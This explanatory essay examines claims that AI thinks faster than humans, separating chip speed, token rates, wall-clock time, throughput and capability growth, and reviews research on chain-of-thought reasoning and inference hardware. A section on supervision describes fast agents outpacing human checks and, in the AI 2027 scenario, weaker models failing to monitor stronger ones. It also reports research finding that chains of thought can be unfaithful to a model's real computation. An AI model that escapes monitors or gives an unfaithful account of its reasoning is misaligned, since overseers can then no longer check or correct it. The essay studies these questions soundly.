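# Does AI Reason Faster Than Humans? The Claims and How They Are Tested

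## What do people mean when they say AI thinks faster than humans?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), forecasters and commentators often claim that machines already think faster than people or soon will. Published figures range from about ten times human speed to more than a hundred million times. Most of that spread comes from differences in what the writers compare. Some compare the switching rate of a chip, some the rate at which a program produces text, and others the time taken to finish a piece of work. A figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which comparison it is based on.

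### Language models, reasoning models and agents

The systems at issue are nearly all language models, which are computer programs that predict how a text continues. Developers train a model on a very large amount of text until it can calculate which token is likely to come next. A token is the unit in which the model reads and writes, on average about three quarters of an English word. To write an answer, the model produces one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so a 150-word paragraph takes about 200 rounds.

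Many models also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer, much as a person works out a long sum on paper. Writing out the steps matters more to the model than to the person. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of AI development, explains why. The calculation behind each token passes through a fixed number of stages, called layers. If a problem needs more steps in sequence than the model has layers, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Each token it writes can carry only a little information, less than 17 bits with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

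A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Developers usually train it with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards attempts with good results. Its thinking speed is roughly its writing speed, but it can write very quickly and still be slow to answer because it writes so much first.

An AI agent is a language model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions so that it can take many actions in a row towards a goal. An agent repairing a faulty program might open some files, change a line, run the tests, read the result and try again. It spends part of its time writing tokens and part waiting for the tests to finish.

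### Five senses of "faster"

| Sense | What people compare | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Component speed | The parts of a chip with the cells of a brain | Switchings or firings per second |
| Serial speed | One model's unbroken line of work with one person's train of thought | Tokens or words per second |
| Wall-clock time | The time from setting a task to having a usable result, at the same quality | Minutes, hours or days |
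| Throughput | The output of all copies of a model at once with that of a person or a workforce | Total tokens per second, or equivalent workers |
| Pace of capability growth | How quickly AI systems improve with how quickly they improved before | Progress per year |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied a standard term, "speed superintelligence", for a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. The definition holds ability fixed, so "faster" means reaching the same intellectual result in less wall-clock time. The system is hypothetical, and the simplest case is a copy of a human mind running on hardware faster than the brain. Bostrom cites component speed as a reason to think such a system is possible, since neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and a microprocessor switches about two billion times.

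The ratio of transistor switching speed to neuron firing speed is ten million to one, but it doesn't show how many switchings a thought requires. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, allows a thousand transistor operations for each firing of a neuron and still concludes that machines could think 10,000 times faster than a human. It presents this calculation as a lower bound on what physics permits, and explicitly not as an estimate of what simulating a neuron would take. The argument fails as a description of existing systems because, as the title of a forum thread puts it, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*.

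The largest figure in circulation comes from *Genesis*, a November 2024 book by the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the former Microsoft research chief Craig Mundie. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Genesis* (2024), the book claims that the average AI supercomputer is already 120 million times faster than the human brain. This is a reviewer's paraphrase with no unit or task attached, and it can only be about hardware. Even as a hardware claim, it is hard to reproduce. In a note to their scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the brain at very roughly 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, and they estimate about the same for a single H100, a leading AI chip of 2024. A cluster of 100,000 such chips, which was very large for that year, would therefore perform about 100,000 times as many operations per second as one brain. The figure in the review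 is about 1,200 times larger than that. Estimates of the brain's computing power are too uncertain to make this calculation reliable or to support any precise multiple.

The numbers for serial speed are far smaller. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, repeats a definition of "powerful AI" that he first gave in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and would take in information and generate actions at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thinks it could be one or two years away, or considerably further, so the range is not a measurement of any product on sale. People who repeat the number tend to leave out his caveat that the response time of the physical world, or of the software the system interacts with, may hold it back, so its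 advantage in wall-clock time may be smaller.

His numbers are also somewhat inconsistent. Later in the same essay, he asks the reader to imagine these systems as a country of 50 million geniuses. He says in one sentence there that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans and that the country could take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. Delays of the kind in his caveat might explain the difference, but he does not say so. The safest reading is that he means AI is a lot faster but has not settled on a multiple.

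*AI 2027* is more exact, which makes it easier to argue with. Its authors set human thinking speed at 10 words per second. In their story a fictional company, OpenBrain, runs a model called Agent-3 at 30 times that speed in March 2027, and its successor Agent-4 at about 50 times, or 500 words per second, in September. Every multiple depends on the human figure. If a person really thinks at five words a second, 50 times becomes 100 times with no change at all in the machine. (The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had made his own estimate of the ratio two years earlier.)

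These are assumptions in a scenario that describes roughly the course of events its authors thought most likely when they published it in April 2025. Their median date for human-level AI was somewhat later than the scenario's, and in July 2025 they pushed their median for a superhuman coder back by another year and a half.

People who talk about millions of copies have throughput in mind. Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could afterwards run millions of instances of it, each able to work alone or with the others. The number of copies and the speed of each copy compete for the same chips, so multiplying the millions by the 10 to 100 does not give a speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, works through an example with 1,000 specialised chips of a kind it expects in 2027. If the operator runs as many copies of a very large model as memory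 allows, there are about 440,000, each writing 45 tokens a second. If the operator instead spreads the model over groups of ten chips and runs only ten copies on each group, there are 1,000 copies, each writing 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is thirty times faster, but the total falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. Using the scenario's figure of 10 words a second for a person, the same model on the same hardware is only three or four times as fast as a person in the first case and about a hundred times as fast in the second.

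The number of tokens a company's systems produce in a day doesn't measure how soon they can answer a single difficult question. Running nine hundred extra copies of a model helps a lot with nine hundred separate questions, but much less with one proof in which each line depends on the line before.

Claims about the present mostly concern wall-clock time. In Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, the economist Noah Smith writes that AI can read an entire scientific literature in a few minutes, and that it writes paragraphs, code and proofs much faster than any human. Reading favours the model more than writing does, because it can process the tokens of a given text in parallel but must write its own one after another. Smith's claims seem right as far as they go, but wall-clock comparisons need equal quality. He says only that the AI extracts "many of the basic conclusions"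 of the literature, which is less than a specialist would take from it. He also calls AI's intelligence "jagged", meaning that people still do some things better. If a model fails at a task, there is no wall-clock time at the required quality to compare, however fast it writes.

Readers often confuse these kinds of speed with the pace of capability growth. Amodei is talking about growth when he recalls that AI struggled with primary-school arithmetic three years earlier, and that some of the strongest engineers he knows now hand over almost all their coding to it. Researchers who track time horizons, the length of task that models can complete, are also studying growth. A model can improve a great deal from one year to the next while each copy writes no faster. It may even answer more slowly if the improvement comes from a longer chain of thought.

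In *AI 2027*, a scenario written by people who expect very rapid change, a large gain in thinking speed produces a much smaller gain in the pace of AI progress. In March 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3. Several copies together do the work of one coder, and *AI 2027* counts them all as equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. This raises the rate of algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in the methods for building AI, by a factor of only four, because more coding brings diminishing returns and other things hold the research up. Improved algorithms have historically supplied about half of all AI progress, and more computing power the other half, so the overall pace only doubles. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the factor of four as an uncertain best guess. By September of the scenario it has risen to about 50, limited mainly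 by a shortage of computing power for experiments. A reader can accept every number about thinking speed and still reject that later figure.

### One prompt, thirteen minutes

The claim that AI thinks faster than humans can hold in one sense and fail in another. In *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, a review of *Genesis*, the lawyer Ralph Losey (2025) describes asking o3 Pro, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, to design a new religion that would spread rapidly in today's age. Kissinger had given the same prompt to an early Anthropic model. The OpenAI model reasoned for thirteen minutes and two seconds before it responded. Losey found this a very long time for AI, "which thinks millions of times faster than we do".

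"Millions of times faster" is defensible as a description of how fast transistors switch, but it is badly wrong for the task Losey set. At one million times human speed, thirteen minutes of machine thinking would equal about 25 years of human thinking. At the *Genesis* review's figure of 120 million, it would equal about 3,000 years. The AI produced an eleven-point plan with extensive sources, which is impressive for a quarter of an hour of work but absurdly little for 3,000 years.

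Still, the model may well have been faster than a person. Someone who needed an eight-hour day to produce an equally good plan would have been about 37 times slower, which falls inside Amodei's range. But nobody timed a person doing the task or compared the quality of two plans. The story's only measure of quality is Losey's statement that he was "blown away".

### What the distinction means for supervision

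People who supervise AI systems need to know which kind of speed they face, because the remedies differ. High serial speed leaves a person less time to stop an agent before its next action. High throughput produces more text than a supervisor can read. For example, 200,000 copies at 30 times human thinking speed produce as much as six million people thinking without a break, and it would take about that many readers to keep up. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the company therefore leaves most of the monitoring to weaker AI models, and humans read only a small share of the output. People need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in a day. When capability grows rapidly, a monitor that could follow one model may not be able to follow the next, as happens in the scenario when Agent-3 has to oversee Agent-4.

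In passages that Losey quotes from *Genesis*, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie conclude that only AI can manage some of the risks of AI in diplomacy, defence and perhaps elsewhere. The figure of 120 million compares chips with neurons and has no bearing on this, even though it makes the conclusion sound inevitable. Whether the conclusion holds depends largely on how often the work has to wait for something outside the machine, which is the limit Amodei mentions in his caveat. People can check an agent's work while it waits for a laboratory result or a signature, but if it acts only on other software, they may never get that chance unless someone builds in a pause.

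## What counts as reasoning in a language model?

A claim that a model reasons faster than a person requires a definition of reasoning that applies to both. Researchers who disagree about whether language models reason often accept the same experimental results but define the word differently. They use three definitions, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

Under the outcome definition, a model reasons if it reaches correct conclusions on problems that take several steps to solve. The evidence is a run of correct answers to problems that are new to the model. It is hard to guarantee that a problem is new, because the training text contains many worked problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compares results on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 exams than on the 2024 ones, while models did worse,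 possibly because the 2024 exams were in their training data.

The valid-steps definition is stricter. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, state it formally for puzzles. A puzzle has states, actions, and a rule V that gives 1 for a legal action in a given state and 0 for an illegal one. A sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T counts as reasoning if V(s_t, a_t) = 1 at every step t and the final state is a goal state, so a right answer that follows an illegal move doesn't count. The evidence comes from a program that checks every step, which is easy to write for a board puzzle and very hard to write for an argument in English.

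Even valid steps may not be the ones the model used. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer. An experimenter has to delete, alter or replace steps and see whether the answer changes, because reading the text can't establish faithfulness.

On the human-process definition, a model reasons if it works through a problem the way a person does. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI claims that his company's model "is reasoning like a human would". Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies AI planning at Arizona State University, thinks the models do something closer to "approximate retrieval" from their training text. He compares the chain of thought to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory. High scores can't show which view is right, because very different processes can reach the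 same answer. Evidence of human-like reasoning would have to show that the same problems are hard for models and people, and that both make the same mistakes. Token counts that rise and fall with human response times would be one sign of this similarity.

### How training produces long chains of thought

In 2022 researchers found that language models did better on simple logic and maths problems if the prompt contained examples of written-out reasoning, or just a request to think step by step. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, do this without prompting because their training has made it a habit. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, a paper from Kambhampati's group, describe the usual procedure, which starts from a language model that can already write plausible working:

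1. The developer gives the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation or a piece of code that has to pass tests.
2. The model writes intermediate text and then a clearly marked answer. It usually makes several attempts, which differ because the choice of each token is partly random.
3. The program marks each answer right or wrong and ignores the intermediate text.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that the sequences that ended in right answers become more likely.

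Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at a hard problem. Twelve go almost straight to an answer and get it wrong, while four write out partial results, check them and get it right. Training then makes everything in those four attempts more likely. Over many thousands of problems, the model picks up whatever habits tend to come before right answers, such as splitting a problem up or going back after a contradiction. These habits use tokens, so the chains of thought can grow long even if nobody rewards length.

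The adjustment also rewards useless detours if they were part of a successful attempt. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an openly documented reasoning model, learned only from whether its answers were correct, so a chain full of errors that happened to end in the right answer received the same reward as a sound one. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts such training gives models any incentive to write faithful chains.

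### Why extra tokens allow more computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks with a fixed number of layers, which makes it useful for them to write down intermediate results. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) summarises the result from complexity theory that a transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input gets, given enough components working in parallel. On standard assumptions, TC⁰ excludes some ordinary tasks, such as tracking five cups through a long series of swaps.

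A transformer with 60 layers computes its first token in 60 stages, whether the cups moved ten times or ten thousand. If it writes down the order of the cups after each swap, every new token starts another pass through all the layers, with the latest order as part of the input. With T tokens and L layers, the longest possible chain of dependent computation grows from L stages to about L × T, though a model may use very little of it.

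Extra tokens can also help without adding to this line of computation, as the 2024 New York University experiment showed. Pfau and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with a row of dots. In their main task, the model had to determine whether any three strings in a list of short digit strings add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. The number of possible triples grows with the cube of the list's length. A model can use each dot to process one pair of strings, then use the next layer to find a third string that completes the triple. It can process all the pairs at the same time.

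The researchers trained a small transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters on ten million examples. On lists of twelve strings, the model that had to answer immediately scored 66%, close to guessing, even though it had five times as many passes through the data. The model with dots before the answer scored 100%. On a second task, matching pairs in a disguised list, the best scores were 78.7% with nothing before the answer, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with a real chain of thought.

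Models had difficulty learning to use the dots. A model trained only on dots stayed at about 71% accuracy. It also needed to see worked solutions that broke the problem into independent pairs. When steps in the worked solutions depended on earlier results, as they usually do in human reasoning, eight out of nine training runs failed to carry anything over to the dots.

Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on ordinary question-answering and maths tests. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found some gains in two large open-weights models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, with five examples in the prompt. On a two-step task about the positions of letters, filler raised DeepSeek's score from 61% to 70%. On a task that required adding two facts, counting up to 50 before the answer raised Kimi's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question didn't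 help, which makes sense because a transformer can't work on a question it hasn't read yet.

These gains are modest but matter for measuring speed. Fifty dots are about as long as fifty written steps, but only the written steps can carry a result from one pass to the next.

### Do the written steps produce the answer?

Valmeekam and colleagues in Kambhampati's group tested whether the content of a chain matters by training models on chains that belonged to the wrong problem. The models had to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The group chose this task because a standard search algorithm, A*, solves such mazes and leaves a record that a program can verify. At each step, A* explores the square with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance still to go. The record lists each square with both distances.

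The researchers trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from solutions alone, some from the correct record of the A* search followed by the solution, and some from an unrelated maze's search record followed by the correct solution. Each test set contained 1,000 mazes. Some of these were cave-like, a type that neither training set included.

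| Mazes used in training | Text before the solution | Solved, same type of maze | Solved, cave-like mazes | Correct solutions with a valid record (same type) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching, without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% | – |
| Branching, without loops | Correct record | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Branching, without loops | Record of another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Randomly placed walls | Correct record | 56.2% | 62.1% | 81.1% |
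| Randomly placed walls | Record of another maze | 89.1% | 95.4% | 0% |

Having some text before the solution made a large difference, but the text didn't need to be about the right maze. The group also mixed correct and swapped records in a smaller training set. A small share of swapped records lowered accuracy, while a large share brought it back to the original level or above. This suggests that the models benefited from a consistent pattern in the text. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), the group's position paper, draws the same conclusion and argues against reading such text as a record of thought.

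Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct records of mazes with random walls from 56.2% to 89.1% on mazes of that type, but the share of its correct solutions that had a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Its reasoning therefore improved under the outcome definition but worsened under the valid-steps definition.

The experiment shows that a chain of thought can help a model even if the text doesn't mean what it appears to mean. It doesn't show that a large commercial model's answers are unaffected by its chain, because the researchers swapped the records in the training data and never altered a chain that a model was using. Their models were also small and trained only on mazes, although retraining Qwen3 8B, a general-purpose language model, gave broadly similar results.

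The theory also limits this conclusion. Even with a very long row of dots, a transformer can't solve problems outside TC⁰. If a sequential problem is long enough, some tokens have to carry intermediate results, even if a human reader wouldn't recognise them. The 30-by-30 mazes may be too small to require this, and their solutions are themselves series of steps that the model writes one at a time.

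In larger models, some steps in a reasoning chain affect the answer and others barely do. Quanta Magazine reports on a 2025 paper from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, that studied leading open reasoning models. Between 30% and 60% of the steps in the models' reasoning chains had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to maths questions, and removing half of the steps barely hurt performance.

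### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about valid steps began in June 2025, when Apple published the paper by Shojaee and colleagues. They used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, two rows of n pieces swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, the solver ferries pairs of people in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom, and in Blocks World, the solver restacks blocks.

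The reasoning models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The researchers took 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary versions of the models did as well as the reasoning versions or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better at medium difficulty. Beyond a certain size, which was seven or eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi, the accuracy of both began to fall to almost zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also started to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm into the prompt didn't help.

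*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the models' failures on the design of the tests. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, and Apple had marked models as failing those cases. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models sometimes stopped because the list of moves was getting too long. Lawsen therefore asked for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks. Several models wrote one in under 5,000 tokens with very high accuracy, though Lawsen could afford only a few trials.

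The River Crossing objection is correct, and Apple's revised paper leaves those cases out. But the models already did badly with three pairs, which need only eleven moves. The objection about output limits is weaker. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, so the 255 moves for eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short anyway. That doesn't fit Shojaee and colleagues' finding that the first illegal move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came after about 40 moves.

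A program for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi shows that a model can state the algorithm, which is in many textbooks. Writing out the solution would take 32,767 moves and over 300,000 tokens. If a harness runs the program, the model solves the puzzle under the outcome definition, but the program alone doesn't show that the model can produce the valid steps itself.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few moves at a time, which removed the output limit, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable versions of River Crossing, it handled 100 pairs with a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work. The length of a solution is therefore a poor guide to how hard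 a problem is for a model.

Later models get further, particularly with outside help. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the strategy for Checker Jumping and split the work into single moves. Most moves were easy, but each model got a few wrong more than half the time. Taking a vote among a model's repeated answers didn't fix these, because the model kept making the same mistake. The difficult moves varied from model to model, so they aren't simply the hardest points in the puzzle.

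To fix this, they had the model sketch eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, and combined several overlapping sketches. With 13 pieces a side, which takes 195 moves, o4-mini's success rate rose from zero to 76%. GPT-5.2, on a setting that keeps its reasoning short, reached 80% with 17 pieces a side, or 323 moves. For the puzzle with 13 pieces a side, the method needs at least 13 predictions per move, or more than 2,500 in all, although those for any one move can run at the same time.

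On their own, fairly recent models still fail on puzzles above a certain size. Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles. Accuracy often dropped by more than 50% beyond a certain size, and longer chains of reasoning didn't reliably help. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have this problem, which he attributed to a quirk in how older models were trained. He cited no test to support this, and these puzzle experiments can't refute it because they only used models older than GPT-5.5.

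A sudden collapse is also weaker evidence against reasoning than it looks. Utsho and colleagues hypothesize that a model with a real algorithm would get worse gradually, while one that matches patterns would fail abruptly. But a solver that follows the right method with occasional slips would also fail abruptly. In their own formula, the chance of a perfect solution is p raised to the number of moves, where p is the chance of getting one move right. A solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would therefore complete eight disks in 77% of attempts, ten disks in 36% and twelve disks in under 2%.

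But careless slips at a constant rate can't explain all of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves. If its error rate were constant and high enough to cause a first mistake after about 40 moves, it would have failed roughly half of those attempts. It also made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake with ten disks, but fewer than 50 with twelve. Its reliability on a single move seems to depend on the size of the whole puzzle, which wouldn't happen if it were simply executing the algorithm.

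Under the human-process definition, the failures could even count in the models' favour. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus welcomed Apple's paper but granted that many people also go wrong with eight disks. Nobody in this dispute gave people the same puzzles under the same conditions, so the experiments provide very little evidence about whether models fail in the way people do.

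### Which definition does a speed claim need?

A claim that AI finishes intellectual work sooner needs only the outcome definition, because the time is measured until there is a correct result, however the AI reached it. Valid steps matter when a person has to follow the argument to trust the result, because wall-clock time then includes checking it. Even then, only the steps in the finished proof or plan need to be valid, not those in the chain of thought that came before.

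Statements such as "50 times human thinking speed" depend on the human-process definition, or something close to it. *AI 2027* bases its multiples on the assumption that a word in a chain of thought represents about as much reasoning as a word of human thinking. The experiments with dots and swapped records give good reason to doubt that.

The number of words in a model's chain of thought isn't a reliable measure of how much it reasoned. If the aim is a correct answer, some of the words are unnecessary. Shojaee and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, models often reached the right solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones. Chains also get shorter as puzzles approach the difficulty at which accuracy collapses, so a short chain may mean that a puzzle was easy or that it was too hard for the model to solve.

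If a chain of thought is meant to consist of valid steps, its length should at least follow the number of steps the problem requires. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this with their mazes. On the type of maze the model had trained on, chain length closely tracked the work A* had to do, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On an unfamiliar type, the correlation was 0.02. They also gave the model 100 grids with nothing between the start and the goal. It solved five, and on many of the others it ran past its 32,000-token limit.

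The length of a model's reasoning has no agreed unit as a measure of human-like thinking, and outsiders can't easily work one out. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models. In 2026, OpenAI released the chain of thought behind a celebrated mathematical proof as a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Customers pay for reasoning by the token, so they can count the tokens, but they can't see which ones contributed to the answer.

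## How fast can a model produce its reasoning?

Customers can measure how fast a model produces tokens, but not how much reasoning each token contains. The measured rates are far lower than the speed of the chips would suggest.

### Why a chip's clock doesn't set the pace

The ten-million-fold advantage in the argument from components comes from comparing a neuron that fires 100 times a second (100 Hz) with a modern chip's clock that ticks a billion times a second (1 GHz). The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used a version of this argument in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In 2024, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, answered it in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* by working out what a chip has to do between one token and the next.

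His example is the A100, an Nvidia chip that runs at 1.41 GHz. One tick lasts less than a nanosecond, and the chip can do nothing useful in that time. Fetching a number from the nearest store on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. A matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of a language model's work, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, however small it is. One that makes good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds. A typical model has about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must happen in order:

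100 microseconds × 200 multiplications = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second

In the 20 milliseconds a model takes to produce one token, the chip's clock ticks about 28 million times and a neuron firing at 100 Hz fires twice. Producing that token uses up nearly all of the chip's ten-million-fold speed advantage over the neuron.

Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than humans. His arithmetic doesn't support a claim that strong, as several people in the thread said. One pointed out that 50 tokens a second is about 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily 100 times an average programmer's output, ignoring quality. Erdil thinks ignoring quality is a mistake, because a model with fewer layers would write even faster, and a program that picked tokens at random would be the fastest of all. GPT-3.5 wrote faster than GPT-4,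 but he would call GPT-4 the faster thinker on any difficult task. He also estimated that a language model writes about 20 times faster than a human types, while a computer multiplies numbers at least ten billion times faster than a human does. These multiples differ so much that a single one for "thinking" isn't very informative.

Another commenter, an engineer who works on AI chips, argued that the ten-million-fold figure is at least a hint of what hardware could do. If each of a model's 175 billion weights had its own multiplier, the machine could run one to two million times faster than the brain, using as much silicon as about 310,000 H100s, the chip that followed the A100. Erdil objected that signals need time to cross such a machine. With 10^15 multipliers on one chip, the speed of light would limit the clock to about 300 kHz. The engineer proposed dividing the machine into thousands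 of chips with optical links, but the links would still delay each token. He also conceded that nobody is likely to build it, because slower hardware shared by many users earns more from the same silicon.

Such a chip produces roughly 50 tokens a second when it is busy enough to cover its cost, but this isn't a physical limit. At 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, the same 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which is about 1,100 tokens a second. To make each multiplication small enough to finish that quickly, an operator has to divide the model among many chips, which adds other delays.

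### Arithmetic, memory, network and latency

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, turned the rough estimate into a detailed model of how quickly a company can run a language model and at what cost. Epoch AI's summary of the paper, which has the same title, divides the time to generate one token into four parts: arithmetic, reading from memory, sending data between chips, and latency, which is the fixed delay in starting each operation regardless of its size.

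When Llama 3 8B, a small open model, runs on an H100 chip, reading its weights from memory takes 300 times as long as the arithmetic. The model has 8 billion weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Each token needs about two arithmetic operations per weight, and the chip can do these 16 billion operations in 16 microseconds. But the chip also has to read all the weights from memory for every token. They take up 16 gigabytes, so reading them at 3.3 terabytes a second takes 4.8 milliseconds.

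An operator can divide the weights among several chips so that each one reads less. The chips must then wait for one another to combine their results about four times per layer. At the speeds that matter here, the length of each wait depends little on how much data they exchange. Epoch AI gives the example of a standard procedure for combining results that takes 30 microseconds on an eight-chip machine even for a single byte.

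In a simplified form of Erdil's model, the best possible time per token is

2 × 4L × t × (√n − 1) + W / (n × B)

where L is the number of layers, t is the delay in passing a message from one chip to the next (about one microsecond), n is the number of chips, W is the size of the weights and B is the memory bandwidth of one chip, meaning how much it can read per second. The first term is waiting and the second is reading. For Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and 140 gigabytes of weights, the best number of H100s is 26. They spend 2.6 milliseconds waiting and 1.6 reading, so they produce about 234 tokens a second. With 104 chips, reading would take only 0.4 milliseconds but waiting would take 5.9, and the speed would fall to about 160. Beyond a certain point, more hardware makes the model slower, even for a customer with unlimited money.

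### Two rules for estimating speed

Erdil derives two rules of thumb from this formula. A model's speed falls with the square root of its size and rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth.

In 2024, the fastest that companies ran Llama 3 8B on Nvidia chips was roughly 400 tokens a second. A model with 70 billion parameters is 8.75 times as large, so by the size rule it should be slower by the square root of 8.75, or about 3, and produce 135 tokens a second. A model with 405 billion parameters should produce 56. Both figures fit the speeds that leading providers achieved. The rule also fits Google's earlier measurements on its own chips, where models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters needed 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token.

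The square root comes from two effects. At the best number of chips, the time per token grows with the cube root of the model's size, because a larger model has more weights to read, and with the two-thirds power of the number of layers, because the layers have to run in order. The number of layers grows roughly with the fourth root of size, so the second effect contributes a sixth root, which multiplied by the cube root gives a square root.

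Under the bandwidth rule, speed grows with the cube root of bandwidth, so a chip with twice the bandwidth runs the same model only 26% faster. Groq, which makes specialised chips, offers up to 80 terabytes a second per chip, about 24 times as much as Nvidia's H100. By the rule, Groq's chips should be up to about 2.9 times as fast, and its service was generally two to three times as fast as the best service on Nvidia hardware.

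The rules hold for dense models, which use all of their weights for every token, and for short texts. DeepSeek-V3 uses only a small share of its weights for each token, so its maximum speed in Erdil's full model is 215 tokens a second, higher than that of the much smaller Llama 3 70B.

Length matters more for reasoning models, because generating each new token requires reading back stored data about all the earlier ones, which is kept in a cache. For Mistral Large 2, after 100,000 tokens, this adds 36 gigabytes of reading per token to the 244 gigabytes of weights. Requests that run together can share one reading of the weights, but each has its own cache, so with more than seven such requests the caches take longer to read than the weights. Each token can therefore take longer and cost more as a chain of thought grows. Newer designs reduce this effect with smaller caches, and DeepSeek-V3's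 is about a sixth the size of Mistral Large 2's.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding, which Google researchers published in 2023, takes advantage of the fact that a model reads in parallel. A small, fast model writes a draft for the large one to check:

1. The small model writes the next few tokens, say five, and records the probability q that it gave to each.
2. The large model reads all five in a single pass and calculates its own probability p for each.
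3. The program keeps each token with probability p/q, or always if p is at least as large as q.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives more probability than the small one does. Then the small model starts a new draft.

The rejections exactly cancel the small model's biases, so the method produces text faster than the large model would alone, with the same probabilities and therefore the same quality.

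If the large model keeps each drafted token with probability α, a round with a draft of γ tokens yields (1 − α^γ)/(1 − α) tokens on average. Erdil found values of α from 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. With α = 0.8 and five-token drafts, each round yields about 3.4 tokens. If the large model needs 20 milliseconds per pass and the small one 2 milliseconds per token, a round takes 30 milliseconds, or about 9 per token instead of 20. For Llama 3.1 405B with Llama 3 8B as the drafter, Erdil's model predicts a rise from 35 to 71 tokens a second at slightly higher cost. The gain depends on the text, since the small model's guesses are better for some prompts than for others.

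### Speeds in 2026

On 13 August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model on sale, at up to 750 tokens a second. OpenAI says this is up to 14 times the speed of its standard service, which implies a standard rate of about 54 tokens a second. That rate is very close to Erdil's figure of 50 from two years and several models earlier.

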